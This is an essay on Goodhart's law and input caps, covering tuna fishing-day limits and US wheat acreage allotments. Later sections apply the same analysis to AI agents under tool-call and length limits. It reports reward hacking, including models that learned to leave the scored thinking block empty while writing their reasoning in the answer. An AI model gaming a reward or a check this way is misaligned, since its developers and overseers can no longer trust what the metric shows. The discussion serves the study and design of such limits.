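R stands for the regulator and A for the agent, while X is a factor that raises the regulator's metric, M_R, without serving its goal. Let X be +2 or −2 with equal probability, whatever the value of the agent's goal, G_A. Across all states, the agent's metric, M_A, is no guide to G_A, because a high G_A makes M_A strongly negative half the time. But the regulator favors states with a high M_R, and most of these have X = +2, which makes M_A exactly twice G_A. The regulator's selection therefore helps an agent who pushes up M_A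 in those states to achieve its own goal.

A day limit can have a similar effect on a fishing company. Without a limit, a fleet with a high catch per day may still have a small total catch, because its boats may spend most of the year in port. Once the limit holds the fleet at 800 days a year, each extra tonne per day adds 800 tonnes to the annual catch, so catch per day becomes an excellent target for the company.

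For cobra effects, the paper writes the agent's goal after the regulator's intervention as

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

where G_A0 is what the agent wanted before and M_R is the metric that now earns a reward. The agent can raise M_R by changing a neglected cause, as the cobra breeders did, or by selecting among existing cases, as a farmer does who collects a payment for idling the worst field.

### Fishing days as misalignment

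Tuna companies wanted to catch a lot of fish cheaply long before anyone limited their days, and the Vessel Day Scheme offers them no reward for fishing less. The looser description of misalignment therefore fits. The formal description does not, because it assumes the reverse order. Here the island states set the limit first, and the companies then choose among the options it leaves open.

The two sides also share some interests. The states sell the days and aim for the highest net return from the tuna, and a company that catches more in a day can pay more for that day. Their interests conflict over the stock, and so over future income. The states are also aware of the companies' motives, since their rules require a yearly briefing on effort creep. Hamer and Teears, whose review serves as that briefing, begin by expecting day limits to encourage owners to get more out of each day.

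Their figures give this expectation little support so far. Average well capacity, an input the scheme doesn't cap, was 16 percent higher in 2023–24 than in 2021–22, while average vessel length, which affects how many days a boat uses up, rose by only 1 percent. Bigger wells could let a vessel stay out longer before unloading. But the average catch per set did not rise over those years and has shown no upward trend since the scheme began. Misalignment describes the incentive in this fishery well, but there is not yet a clear failure for it to explain.

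### Allotments as a cobra effect

Acreage allotments changed what farmers stood to gain as well as what they could do. A wheat grower who stayed within the allotment could get price support on the crop, through government loans and purchases. If the support price is above the market price, the grower's position is roughly

payoff = profit at market prices + (support price − market price) × bushels

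with the second term available only if planted acres do not exceed the allotment. Take an allotment of 50 acres, a support price of $2.00 and a market price of $1.60. At 20 bushels an acre, support is worth $400 to the grower, and at 25 bushels it is worth $500. Acreage matters only for passing the test. After that, the reward grows with the harvest, which the government wanted to shrink.

The farming case is closer to a cobra effect than the tuna scheme is, because the government created part of the incentive, but it still matches only loosely. People in the cobra story earned more by delivering more of the metric, whereas a wheat grower gained no extra price support by planting fewer acres than the allotment. Growers also wanted good yields before any program existed. Price support strengthened that wish, but there is little sign that it did so by much, since growers of the quota crops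 increased their fertilizer use more slowly than other farmers in the early 1950s.

The Soil Bank's one-year reserve was a better match, because it did pay for each acre below the allotment. County committees adjusted the payment to each farm's productivity, which reduced the advantage of owning a poor farm. But according to the USDA Economic Research Service, the committees set one rate per farm for each crop, so a farmer still gained by offering the farm's worst field.

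Corn growers had no marketing quotas, so they could ignore their acreage allotments and feed the extra corn to their own animals or sell it at the market price. In the main corn counties, complying farms had 20 percent of the planted acreage in 1954, 40 percent in 1955 and 12 percent in 1958. The reward for complying shrank from 1956, when farmers who ignored their allotments could also get price support, at 25 to 30 cents a bushel less. Total corn plantings in these counties stayed near 60 million acres in 1954 and 1955, apparently because other farmers planted what the complying farms gave up. None of the subtypes covers this failure, because total acreage did not fall and nobody needed to work around the limit.

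### Lawful adjustment and false reports

None of these farmers had to lie. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) separates two concerns that the popular saying combines. Campbell studied how people exploit a metric that affects them, while Goodhart noticed that an inference about a system fails when the rules change. Using a larger net is an example of Goodhart's concern, and falsifying a logbook entry is an example of Campbell's.

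Hamer and Teears report that, since about 2010, tuna logbooks have increasingly understated fishing days because crews recorded searching as transit. The scheme counts both searching and travel between fish aggregating devices as fishing. The review does not establish why crews do this. Some may want to support a claim for a non-fishing day, which costs the company nothing. Satellite buoys may also have blurred the categories, since skippers who steer straight for a known device feel less like they are searching for fish.

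The false entries do not seem to have made the cap ineffective. Except in the early years, the scheme's totals have risen and fallen with estimates from satellite tracking, although the satellite estimates are somewhat higher. Regional scientists do not see the individual claims for non-fishing days, so they cannot tell how much of that gap comes from claims a state should have refused.

Logbook errors can mislead researchers even when the cap works. If a fleet catches 16,000 tonnes in 800 days but logs 100 of those days as transit, its catch per day appears to be nearly 23 tonnes instead of 20. An analyst who relied on the logbooks would mistake the bad bookkeeping for effort creep.

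Wheat acreage in the late 1950s looks at first like a plainer case of cheating. After subtracting the land that growers had put in the Soil Bank's one-year reserve, the USDA Economic Research Service calculated that national allotments permitted 42.2 million acres in 1957, but farmers harvested 43.8 million. In 1958 they harvested 53.4 million against a permitted 49.7 million. (The agency's regional table gives 53.0 million for that harvest.)

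Much of this excess was legal. Eldridge (1957), in *Wheat Acreage Shifts in Michigan and the Implications*, explains that any farmer could grow 15 acres of wheat without penalty, however small the farm's allotment. A grower with an allotment of 8 acres could plant 15 and lose only the price support on wheat. About 84 percent of Michigan's wheat farms planted 15 acres or less. Records of 978 farms in southern Michigan show that those of more than 180 acres had cut their wheat by nearly half from the 1951–53 average, while those of 70 acres or less had cut it by 19 percent. In Sanilac County, one of the four areas covered, growers exceeded their combined allotment by 10 percent in 1957.

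The regional figures fit this explanation. In 1957 the hard winter wheat states, which include Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, harvested 2.1 million fewer acres than they were allowed. The other four regions all harvested more than they were allowed, by a total of 3.7 million acres, which left a national overrun of about 1.5 million acres. The excess was 20 percent in the soft winter wheat states, which include Michigan, Ohio and Indiana.

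False reporting of wheat acreage would also have been hard. Under the rules in the Federal Register (1958), officials were to measure farms and notify the operator of any excess. The operator could then destroy the extra wheat before a deadline. A grower who harvested it could still postpone or avoid the penalty by storing the excess grain or delivering it to the government. Wheat cut or grazed while green did not count, and in some counties neither did a mixture of grains that was less than half wheat. Farms that used their whole wheat crop at home were also exempt, up to 30 acres according to an editorial note to the U.S. Code.

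For larger growers, the penalty on excess wheat was 45 percent of the parity price, an official benchmark that tracked farmers' costs, according to another note to the U.S. Code. In 1957 that came to about $1.12 a bushel, when wheat sold for $1.93. In a court case published by Leagle, an Ohio farmer with an allotment of 11 acres for 1956 sowed 19. His excess was 192 bushels, or 8 acres at 24 bushels each. He would have owed nothing if he had sown 15 acres, but above 15 the excess was counted from his 11-acre allotment.

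The acreage totals do not separate exempt land from land whose owners paid the penalty or escaped measurement, so the amount of illegal planting is unknown. Congress evidently thought the exemption too generous. For the 1962 crop it reduced the 15 acres to 13.5, or to the farm's largest wheat acreage in the previous three years if that was less. It also raised the penalty to 65 percent of parity for crops harvested from 1964 on.

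### Five tests

Each explanation of a shortfall implies that a particular change would remove it. If farmers' choice of land is responsible, choosing the idled land by lot should help. If people use more of the uncapped inputs, holding those inputs fixed should restore the expected result. An extremal failure should appear only under deep caps. If the failure occurs because somebody is pursuing output, it should disappear when a person indifferent to output takes over. Background growth should also appear where no cap applies.

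The table compares the main cases on these tests. Nobody has run most of the tests as experiments, so many entries are inferences from the evidence in the preceding sections. The column for an indifferent operator is a thought experiment. A dash means the test does not apply or there is no useful evidence.

| Case | Idle land by lot | Hold free inputs fixed | Compare shallow and deep caps | Operator indifferent to output | Trend where no cap applies |
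|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna, fishing days since 2008 | – | No clear shortfall to remove | – | Little change | Also flat outside the states' waters, though other limits apply there |
| Northern prawns, hull and engine | – | Removes the effect of longer headropes, size unknown | – | Headropes stay short | – |
| Salmon seiners, tonnage | – | Removes the extra gear | – | No extra gear | – |
| Salmon gillnet-troll boats, tonnage | – | Cap works less well | – | Cap works less well | – |
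| Halibut, season length | – | Longer season, similar catch | Shorter openings did not clearly raise daily catch | Longer season | – |
| Wheat, cotton and other quota crops, 1952–60 | Smaller jump in yields by 1955 | Fertilizer makes little difference | Deep wheat cut worked, and second cotton cut beat the first | Smaller jump in yields, less crop switching | Yields rose about as much by 1960 |
| Corn, land idled 1964–86 | Removes perhaps a quarter of the slippage | Probably removes much of the rest | No independent evidence | Removes most of it | – |
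| Flue-cured tobacco, acreage limit to 1964 | – | Lowers yields, by 12 percent at most | – | Lowers yields | Corn yields show no break in 1965 |

The extremal explanation fits the cases worst. There is no good evidence in any of them that a cap worked while it was mild and failed because it became severe. The choice of land matters for some crops, but it accounts for only part of the slippage where researchers could measure it. Changes in the free inputs matter in most of the fisheries, and probably for corn and tobacco.

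The indifferent operator is a less precise test than it appears. A farmer who doesn't care about output but dislikes work would still idle the small, steep field across the river. An equally indifferent fisher might never buy a satellite receiver, so the test would remove background growth along with any response to the cap. It is better to look first at the trend where no cap applies, and to ask about motives only for changes that this trend doesn't explain.

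The gillnet-troll boats show why the test matters. After losing tonnage, their owners would cut back on labor, fuel and gear, but an operator who did not care about profit would have no reason to do so. Here the pursuit of profit makes the cap more effective, even though these owners' goals differ from the regulator's as much as any seine-boat owner's do.

### Who causes the failure, and how

The labels fit together best if "adversarial" describes who causes a failure and the other three variants describe how it happens. Manheim and Garrabrant support this reading by saying that other agents can cause failures of any of the other three kinds. Manheim evidently also wrote a reply beneath *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which makes the stronger claim that every failure involving several agents is caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination and could also happen to a single agent.

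The formal frame makes the division clearer. Let W(s) be the owner's profit in state s, and L the limit on the capped input. The owner chooses

s* = the state with the highest W(s) among those with x(s) ≤ L

The regulator expected s₀, a state with the same amount of the capped input and everything else as before. If Q is output, the failure is

Q(s*) − Q(s₀)

The function W shows who moved away from s₀ and why. Comparing s* with s₀ shows how they did it, whether by using a larger net, choosing a better set of fields, or switching to an alternative input that became worthwhile only under a severe cap.

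One failure can therefore have two labels. When prawn fishers lengthen their headropes, the failure is both adversarial and causal. When a farmer idles the worst field, the failure is also adversarial, but it resembles the regressional variant because the farmer is choosing among imperfectly measured acres. When an authority retires the ten vessels with the most recorded days, the failure is regressional and there is no adversary. Neither label applies to better equipment that owners would have bought anyway.

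On this reading, most recorded failures of input caps are adversarial by a causal route. The prawn trawlers, salmon seiners and Faroese pair trawlers all fit. The farmers who moved land from wheat into feed grains also fit, if the goal was to reduce the total grain surplus. The evidence is strongest for fishing and crop switching, and weaker for yields, where the effects of better land, closer attention and ordinary progress are hard to separate.

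Using both labels also helps regulators. The first identifies what the owner gains from output, which an output quota or a tax could change. The second identifies the input that needs a limit. A regulator who knows only that fishers are "gaming" the day limit does not know whether to measure nets, engines or wells.

One good objection to this reading, however, comes from the 2018 paper's own definitions. Under them, a failure is causal when an action by the regulator produces the collapse, and adversarial when an agent with different goals produces it. Both definitions depend on who produces the collapse, while the regressional and extremal definitions depend only on the mechanism. With an input cap, the regulator sets the limit and the owner responds, so both contribute to the result. "Adversarial by a causal route" makes sense only if "causal" means that someone, no matter who, intervened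 on a neglected cause.

"Adversarial" also suggests more hostility than most of these people had. The adversary in Garrabrant's original account manipulates the proxy itself, while a fisher under a day limit doesn't try to manipulate the count of days and would prefer that the authority didn't use it. The halibut fishermen who fished to build a record for a license fit the original account better than the prawn fishers do.

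A fleet can defeat a cap even when every owner shares the regulator's goal. Suppose there are 50 identical boats, and each extra tonne caught today reduces the fleet's later catches by 1.5 tonnes, spread evenly. All the owners would be better off if nobody caught the extra tonne. But the boat that catches it gains 1 tonne and loses only 0.03 tonnes later, so each owner has a reason to buy a better net. Persuading the owners to care about the stock would achieve little, because they already do. They need a way to hold one another to an agreement. The reply beneath *Some Comments* mentions such tragedies of the commons as cases that do not fit the model of one party giving orders to another.

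These objections limit the answer without overturning it. It describes past failures better than any single variant does, but it does not predict which caps will fail, because profit-seeking owners are also present where caps succeed. To predict failure, a regulator has to know whether the uncapped inputs can replace the capped one. The word "who" also assumes a party with aims, which is safe for a fishing company but disputed for an AI system.

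### Critics of the four variants

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* describes the adversarial variant as useful but far broader than the others, and tries to divide it by what is wrong with the incentive. In some cases, the best outcome for the agent is not the one the principal wanted. In others, the incentive is badly shaped at one point, as when a tax rate jumps at a certain income and people near that income change their behavior to stay below it. In a third kind, information is corrupted because the agent finds it easier to deceive the principal than to do the job.

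This division covers features of input caps that the four variants miss. The 15-acre exemption was a badly shaped incentive, because a farm with an 11-acre allotment faced no penalty at 15 acres but a penalty on 5 acres at 16. The Vessel Day Scheme has similar jumps. A vessel just under 80 meters uses one day for each day it fishes, while one just over 80 meters uses a day and a half. The remedy is to smooth out these jumps, which differs from the remedy for a free input or a false logbook.

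The same essay's case against the regressional variant depends on how broadly Goodhart's law is defined. Under a broad definition, any attempt to pursue a goal through an imperfect proxy may fail. The essay prefers a narrower one that counts only failures beyond the error that the imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. The retired fishing vessels would then not count as a case of Goodhart's law, since a correct forecast would have included the role of luck. The worst field would still count, because the farmer's choice removes only half as much wheat as a lottery would, and the measure's imperfection alone does not explain the difference.

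That is a good reason to prefer the narrower definition for input caps. It separates cases in which somebody exploits an error from those in which the error was only present. Little would be lost by adopting it, because none of the documented failures in fishing or farming was due to chance alone.

### Mistakes in the regulator's model

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead classifies failures by the regulator's mistaken beliefs. A regulator can be wrong about which factors cause which, about the form of the relationship or about the distribution of the random parts. Each of these beliefs can be wrong from the start, out of date or made false by the regulator's own action, which gives nine kinds of failure.

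Two cases that are hard to classify under the four variants fit easily here. In the background growth case, the model of how catch depends on fishing days is outdated. In the worst-field case, the official treats differences between fields as random when the farmer is choosing fields based on them. The essay warns in general terms that a plan designed for chance errors will probably fail against errors that somebody has chosen.

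The typology is less clear about agents. Its appendix groups the adversarial variant with outdated models, where the environment has changed since the regulator learned about it. But if owners buy larger nets because of the limit, the regulator's own action made the model wrong, which is a separate category. The typology also attributes every failure to a misunderstanding. The tuna states understand effort creep but could still end up with more fishing than they want if they could not agree on a tighter limit. By the typology's definition, a regulator who foresees the response and sets the best available cap has not suffered a Goodhart failure. That is consistent, but the regulator still has to deal with a depleted stock.

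### The Lucas critique and multitask work

Economists had tools for these problems before anyone described the four variants. Manheim calls Goodhart's observation a precursor of the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in 1976. Lucas recommended building people's reactions into forecasts. To do this, an economist estimates what stays the same when policy changes, such as technology and preferences, and uses those estimates to work out people's new decisions.

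In the earlier example with two interchangeable inputs, an analyst who knew the production formula and both costs could have predicted the owner's switch to X before anyone set a cap. The analyst would only need to assume that the owner responds to costs, not that the owner is an adversary. Dupont's elasticity estimates for British Columbia's salmon fleet allow the same kind of prediction.

This description explains lawful adjustment more exactly than the adversarial label does, and it makes testable predictions. It explains false logbooks less well, unless the forecaster also models what crews gain by lying and how likely they are to get caught. It is also less useful for inventions, because nobody can estimate the cost of a device that does not exist.

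Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom addressed a related problem in 1991. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the employee's attention, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to offer a weak bonus or none. The employer can also limit which other activities the employee may pursue.

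An input cap reverses this. It restricts an activity that the regulator can measure, and effort may shift to activities that the regulator cannot measure. Whether it does depends on how the activities interact, the same condition that distinguished the seiners from the gillnet-troll boats. The model also treats restrictions and rewards as parts of one package, so it accounts for the pairing of acreage allotments with price support, which the four variants omit.

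The two-input example shows how much such a combination can cost. With E capped at 50 and the old price, the owner produces 160. If the price of output rises by 20 percent and the inputs cost the same, the owner adds X until

1.2 × 10/√(50 + X) = 1.25

At that point E + X is about 92 and output is 192, only 8 below the level before the cap. Without a cap, the higher price would have raised output to 240, so the cap still lowers output by 48. But a government that compared the harvest before and after would see almost no change, and might blame growers for evading the cap when its own price policy had paid them to produce more.

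## Predicting how an AI system will work around a limit

A government that pairs an acreage cap with price support can predict much of the result, because it knows the price it offers and roughly what its growers can do. Developers who limit an AI system can reason in the same way. Suppose a company limits an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, to 20 web searches per question. The company can forecast the effect in four steps:

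1. Name the outcome that the limit should restrain. Here it is probably the cost of an answer, since nobody minds searches as such.
2. List the free inputs, such as the length of the agent's reasoning or the number of pages it opens.
3. Ask how well each free input can replace a search, and what it costs.
4. Predict growth in the inputs that are good, cheap replacements, and a decline in those that are useful only together with searches.

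The third step requires knowing both what the training objective penalizes and what the developer pays for. A fishing company pays for its own nets, but a trained model has a reason to use less text only if its training objective penalizes length. The input most likely to cause trouble is therefore one that the objective doesn't penalize but that costs the developer a lot of money. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The paper argues that training pushes models toward flaws in the scoring because exploiting them takes less computation than doing the task properly.

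A forecaster also has to identify how the system could adjust to the limit. Training under a limit makes behavior that scores well under it more likely. An agent can also adjust during a task if its instructions mention the limit. If the limit is absent from both training and the instructions, the agent can't prepare for it, though the limit can still end a task early.

A developer usually wants lower costs and equally good answers, while a fisheries authority wants a smaller catch. A limit on an AI agent has therefore worked if the agent replaces an expensive search with a little cheap reasoning and still gets the answer right.

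### The nearest theorem

The closest formal result is about incomplete objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them (J < L). The person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources limit the possible states to those with C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k has a minimum, b_k.

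If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Whether this harms the person overall depends on a further condition. For every utility level u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

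must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the following conclusion. Whatever u is, and whichever attributes the objective includes, full optimization pushes utility down to u or lower, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. (If the robot's score never settles, utility may recover for a time, but it keeps returning to such levels.) Diminishing returns are the typical reason for the condition to hold, because each further gain in a favored attribute is then worth less than what the person gives up for it.

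Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that A and B start at 1 and C and D at 7, and that the system's objective is A + B. Utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources toward A and B, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when A and B reach 7.07 and C and D reach zero. The objective rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

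Under an input cap, the inputs that the rule omits go up because they serve the objective, whereas in the theorem, the attributes that the objective omits go down because they compete with it for resources. Both effects occur when the developer pays for an uncapped input, such as the text an agent writes. The developer values the money left in the budget, but if the objective omits it, an agent that writes more text reduces it.

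The theorem does not show which caps will fail, because it assumes that the robot can always turn a loss in an omitted attribute into a gain in a favored one. For a cap, this would mean that every uncapped input can replace the capped one, which was not true of British Columbia's gillnet-troll boats. One of the remedies does apply to caps. If the robot has to hold the omitted attributes constant, and its objective weights the others as the person does, any gain in the objective is also a gain for the person. The equivalent for a cap is to limit the uncapped inputs as well.

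### The robot that walked on its elbows

Developers can only list the free inputs they think of. An early warning came from the research behind *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), which describes how an injured robot can search a map of thousands of behaviors, computed in advance, for one that still works. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Cully and colleagues built such a map for a simulated six-legged robot. An evolutionary search looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

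The search fixed the robot's foot contact at zero and rewarded speed, rather than rewarding the robot for touching the ground less, so the case resembles an input cap. The team had overlooked that the rest of the robot's body was still unrestricted.

In another experiment from the collection, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and expected the arm to do little more than push a box around. The search produced a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside.

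Both searches tried a very wide range of movements. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely, can reward only outputs the model already produces occasionally. For a language model, the best starting point for the list is therefore what it already does.

### Limits on part of an answer

Developers often set limits to save money or to keep a test manageable. There is little clear evidence that AI systems get around such limits by substitution. The best-documented case involves reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working, called thinking, between two markers before answering. Thinking improves accuracy on hard problems but wastes computation on easy ones, so developers have trained hybrid models that can leave the thinking block empty.

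*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training gives extra reward for leaving the thinking block empty. A correct answer scored 2 points without thinking and 1 point with it, while a wrong answer scored −1 without thinking and 0 with it. To detect thinking, the scoring program checked only whether the block was empty. Models learned to close the block at once and do their working in the answer. In one existing model trained this way, answers "without thinking" to problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for answers with thinking.

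Gan and colleagues also trained a model with this reward and counted how many of its supposedly unthinking answers contained words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The share was 3.9 percent after 100 training steps, 17.9 percent after 300 and 94.2 percent after 500. The steady rise suggests that the reward caused the change. This is a cobra effect, which the Soil Bank's one-year reserve came close to producing. The developer rewards an empty block, and the model earns the reward without saving computation. Anyone following the forecasting steps would have predicted this, because reasoning tokens are about as useful on either side of a marker, and the reward included no penalty for tokens in the answer.

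The existing model still used less computation overall. Across five mathematics benchmarks (standard test sets), it averaged 8,140 tokens per problem, down from 12,736 for the model it was trained from, though other features of the training may explain part of the reduction. Its accuracy fell from 37.0 to 34.5 percent.

Gan and colleagues capped the free input, which was the length of answers given without thinking. For each question, they measured the length of the final answer when the model did think, and an answer without thinking lost 2 points if it was more than twice that long. After 500 steps, only 5.1 percent of answers without thinking contained the telltale words, and the finished model's answers in this mode averaged 837 tokens. Overall, the model used 5,893 tokens per problem and got 41.0 percent right. An earlier method that set the same length limit for every question worked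 less well, because a limit loose enough for a hard problem leaves room for hidden working on an easy one.

A model can also put reasoning in its answer when nothing rewards it for doing so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, with its thinking switched off. Its answers to the AIME problems averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 11,395 with thinking on, and its accuracy fell from 63 to 24 percent. In tests of three Qwen3 models, a separate language model judged that 92 to 100 percent of the answers given with thinking off still contained reasoning. To find out why, the researchers trained one model on examples with and without thinking, and another only on examples without it. With thinking off, the first model's answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 averaged 2,971 tokens and the second's averaged 430. Training did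 not reward either model for disguising its reasoning. The first had apparently picked up habits from the thinking examples, so a developer who called this evasion would be making the same mistake as a regulator who blames a cap for background productivity growth. Better training data helped, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports far less reasoning in the non-thinking answers of a model with separate internal pathways for the two modes.

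### Limits on total length

A penalty on the whole response leaves no free place to put the working. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, gave a correct response a reward of

1 + α / √length

and a wrong one nothing. A larger α means stronger pressure to be brief. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and also tested it on harder ones:

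| Test | Original model | α = 4 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,629 tokens, 92.6% correct | 218 tokens, 90.1% | 133 tokens, 87.6% |
| MATH500 | 4,141 tokens, 92.4% | 1,906 tokens, 91.3% | 816 tokens, 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,816 tokens, 54.7% | 9,056 tokens, 55.7% | 7,242 tokens, 42.3% |

At α = 4 the limit worked. The model dropped the thinking block from all but 26 of its 1,319 answers on GSM8K and kept it for all 30 AIME problems. At α = 10 responses became even shorter, but accuracy on the harder tests fell by more than 12 points. This is closer to an extremal failure than anything in the records of fishing and farming. The pressure still shortened responses, but the assumption that a shorter response would be about as accurate no longer held.

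Ling and colleagues also tried just asking the original model to write as little as possible. Its responses shrank to 619 tokens on GSM8K but grew to 13,783 on the AIME, and accuracy fell on both.

Other developers have had to choose between brevity and quality. The makers of Hermes 4, an open model, tried training it to stop thinking after 20,000 tokens. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), its benchmark scores dropped, so they settled on 30,000. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) finds that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes models worse.

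The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one way this can happen in a model that generates search queries. A response may be short because the user's intention is obvious, or because the model has produced a popular query without using what the user provided. The theorem fits this case better than the cap does, because a length penalty omits a valued attribute, attention to the user. The report also warns against rewarding an exact length, because a model can reach that length by repeating itself.

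Some limits act only while a model is writing, so it has no chance to learn a way around them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small reasoning model less likely to choose words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Responses shrank by about 1,000 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes penalizing a list of such words during training, to keep reasoning out of answers that should be direct. A model could avoid that penalty by reasoning in unlisted words, so its developers should check total length as well as the listed words.

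### Limits on steps and tool calls

Limits on an agent's steps often do nothing except end the task early. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), researchers stopped a coding agent after 60 turns. When they repeated the 112 runs that had hit this limit, this time allowing 120 turns, 108 finished.

Whether the agent knows about the limit matters. In the coding benchmark used in *Scrouting* (2026), the agent gets 50 calls to the model but is never told about this limit. When the calls run out, the benchmark submits whatever the agent has written. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents had 120 commands, and those that could not see a running count tended to use them all exploring the code and submit nothing. The researchers therefore added the count to the output of every command.

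Agents rarely reach other limits. *CodeClash* (2025) limited agents to 30 turns and $1 of spending per round. Some models often ran out of turns, but almost none reached the spending limit. *SWE-CI* (2026) allowed 20 turns, and weaker models tended to use them all while stronger ones finished early. None of these results shows agents packing more work into each step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, come closer to a proper test. Their agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered difficult research questions by searching the web and opening pages. They set the same limit on each of the two tools and stopped the agent if it used up either:

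| Limit per tool | Agent sees remaining budget | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

When the agent could not see its budget, lowering the limit from 100 to 10 cut searches by 45 percent and cost by 47 percent. The agent also opened fewer pages, although it was far below its page limit. It finds pages by searching, so it uses the two inputs together, as the gillnet-troll boats do with tonnage and gear.

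When the agent was shown a running count of its budget, it opened 82 percent more pages, its cost rose by 31 percent, and its accuracy returned to about the level it had with a limit of 100. The lower limit still achieved about two thirds of its original saving. This is a kind of substitution that most developers would welcome. The accuracy gain of 2.5 points is modest compared with run-to-run variation of about 1.2 points, and the running count may not explain all of it, because the agent also received advice on how to use its tools.

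Training can move more of the work from code into text. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) trained models that could run computer code up to four times per mathematics problem, and penalized code runs when the answer was correct, except on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, their model averaged 0.02 code runs per problem, compared with 0.83 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty, and its accuracy was 92.8 percent instead of 91.0. On the 2024 AIME, it averaged 1.45 runs instead of 2.02, and its accuracy was 37.1 percent instead of 33.8. On another competition, its accuracy was 2.4 points lower. When Fang and Sun blocked code entirely, the penalized model scored 4.8 points higher than the unpenalized one on the AIME, so it had learned to do in text some of what the unpenalized model did in code.

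The same method barely reduced web searches on factual questions, from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. Fang and Sun suggest that these questions need outside knowledge. A model can work out a sum by reasoning, but not a fact it never learned. Fang and Sun also say they had to stop training early.

Harsher penalties can suppress useful tool calls. Fang and Sun tested this in a small model allowed one code run per problem, adding the penalty directly to the reward without the safeguard that kept it secondary to correctness. On the 2025 AIME, average runs per problem fell from 0.97 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 26.7 to 20.0 percent, a difference of only two problems out of 30. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

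*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that tool calls keep rising during ordinary training and that many of them are unnecessary. Its method made 18 percent fewer calls than ordinary training and raised accuracy by 1.85 points. Because tool use can rise during training anyway, a limited agent, like a capped fleet, needs a comparison case, which here is an agent with the same training and no limit.

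### A forecast for an agent with eight tool calls

Consider a company whose agent answers technical questions from customers. The agent makes 20 tool calls per question and writes 161 tokens of reasoning before each. A call costs 1 cent, including the cost of reading the result, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning also cost 1 cent. The cost per question is

20 × (1 + 0.161) = 23.2 cents

The company wants to spend less without giving worse answers, so it limits the agent to 8 calls. If the agent uses each call as it did before, the cost falls by 13.9 cents to 9.3 cents.

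| Input | Can it replace a call? | Cost to the company | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before each call | Well for planning and calculation, poorly for missing facts | 0.1 cents per 100 tokens | Grows |
| Work done in each call, such as several commands in one script | Very well, if the tool allows it | More text to read | Grows |
| The model's own knowledge | Well for common facts | Almost nothing, but more errors on obscure ones | Grows on easy questions |
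| Tools that the limit does not cover | Well, if they do the same job | The price of those tools | Grows |
| Comparing the results of different calls | No, because it needs the calls | – | Shrinks |

Two studies give a rough idea of how much the reasoning might grow. *PRIOR* (2026) compared three sets of training examples that differ in how many tool calls they contain. The examples with the most calls average 161 tokens of reasoning before each one, and those with the fewest average 623. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that agents that make fewer calls think longer before each, and that over 70 percent of their calls succeed. Neither study imposed a limit, so 623 tokens is a guess at how far a limited agent might go. At that figure the cost is

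8 × (1 + 0.623) = 13.0 cents

and the company keeps about three quarters of the expected saving.

The result depends heavily on the price of a call. If a call cost less than about 0.15 cents, the same growth in reasoning would make the limited agent more expensive than the unlimited one. Limiting calls is therefore a poor way to save money when the calls are quick commands on the company's own computers. The size of each call matters even more. If the agent also put so much into each call that each one cost 2 cents, the total would be 21.0 cents and most of the saving would be gone.

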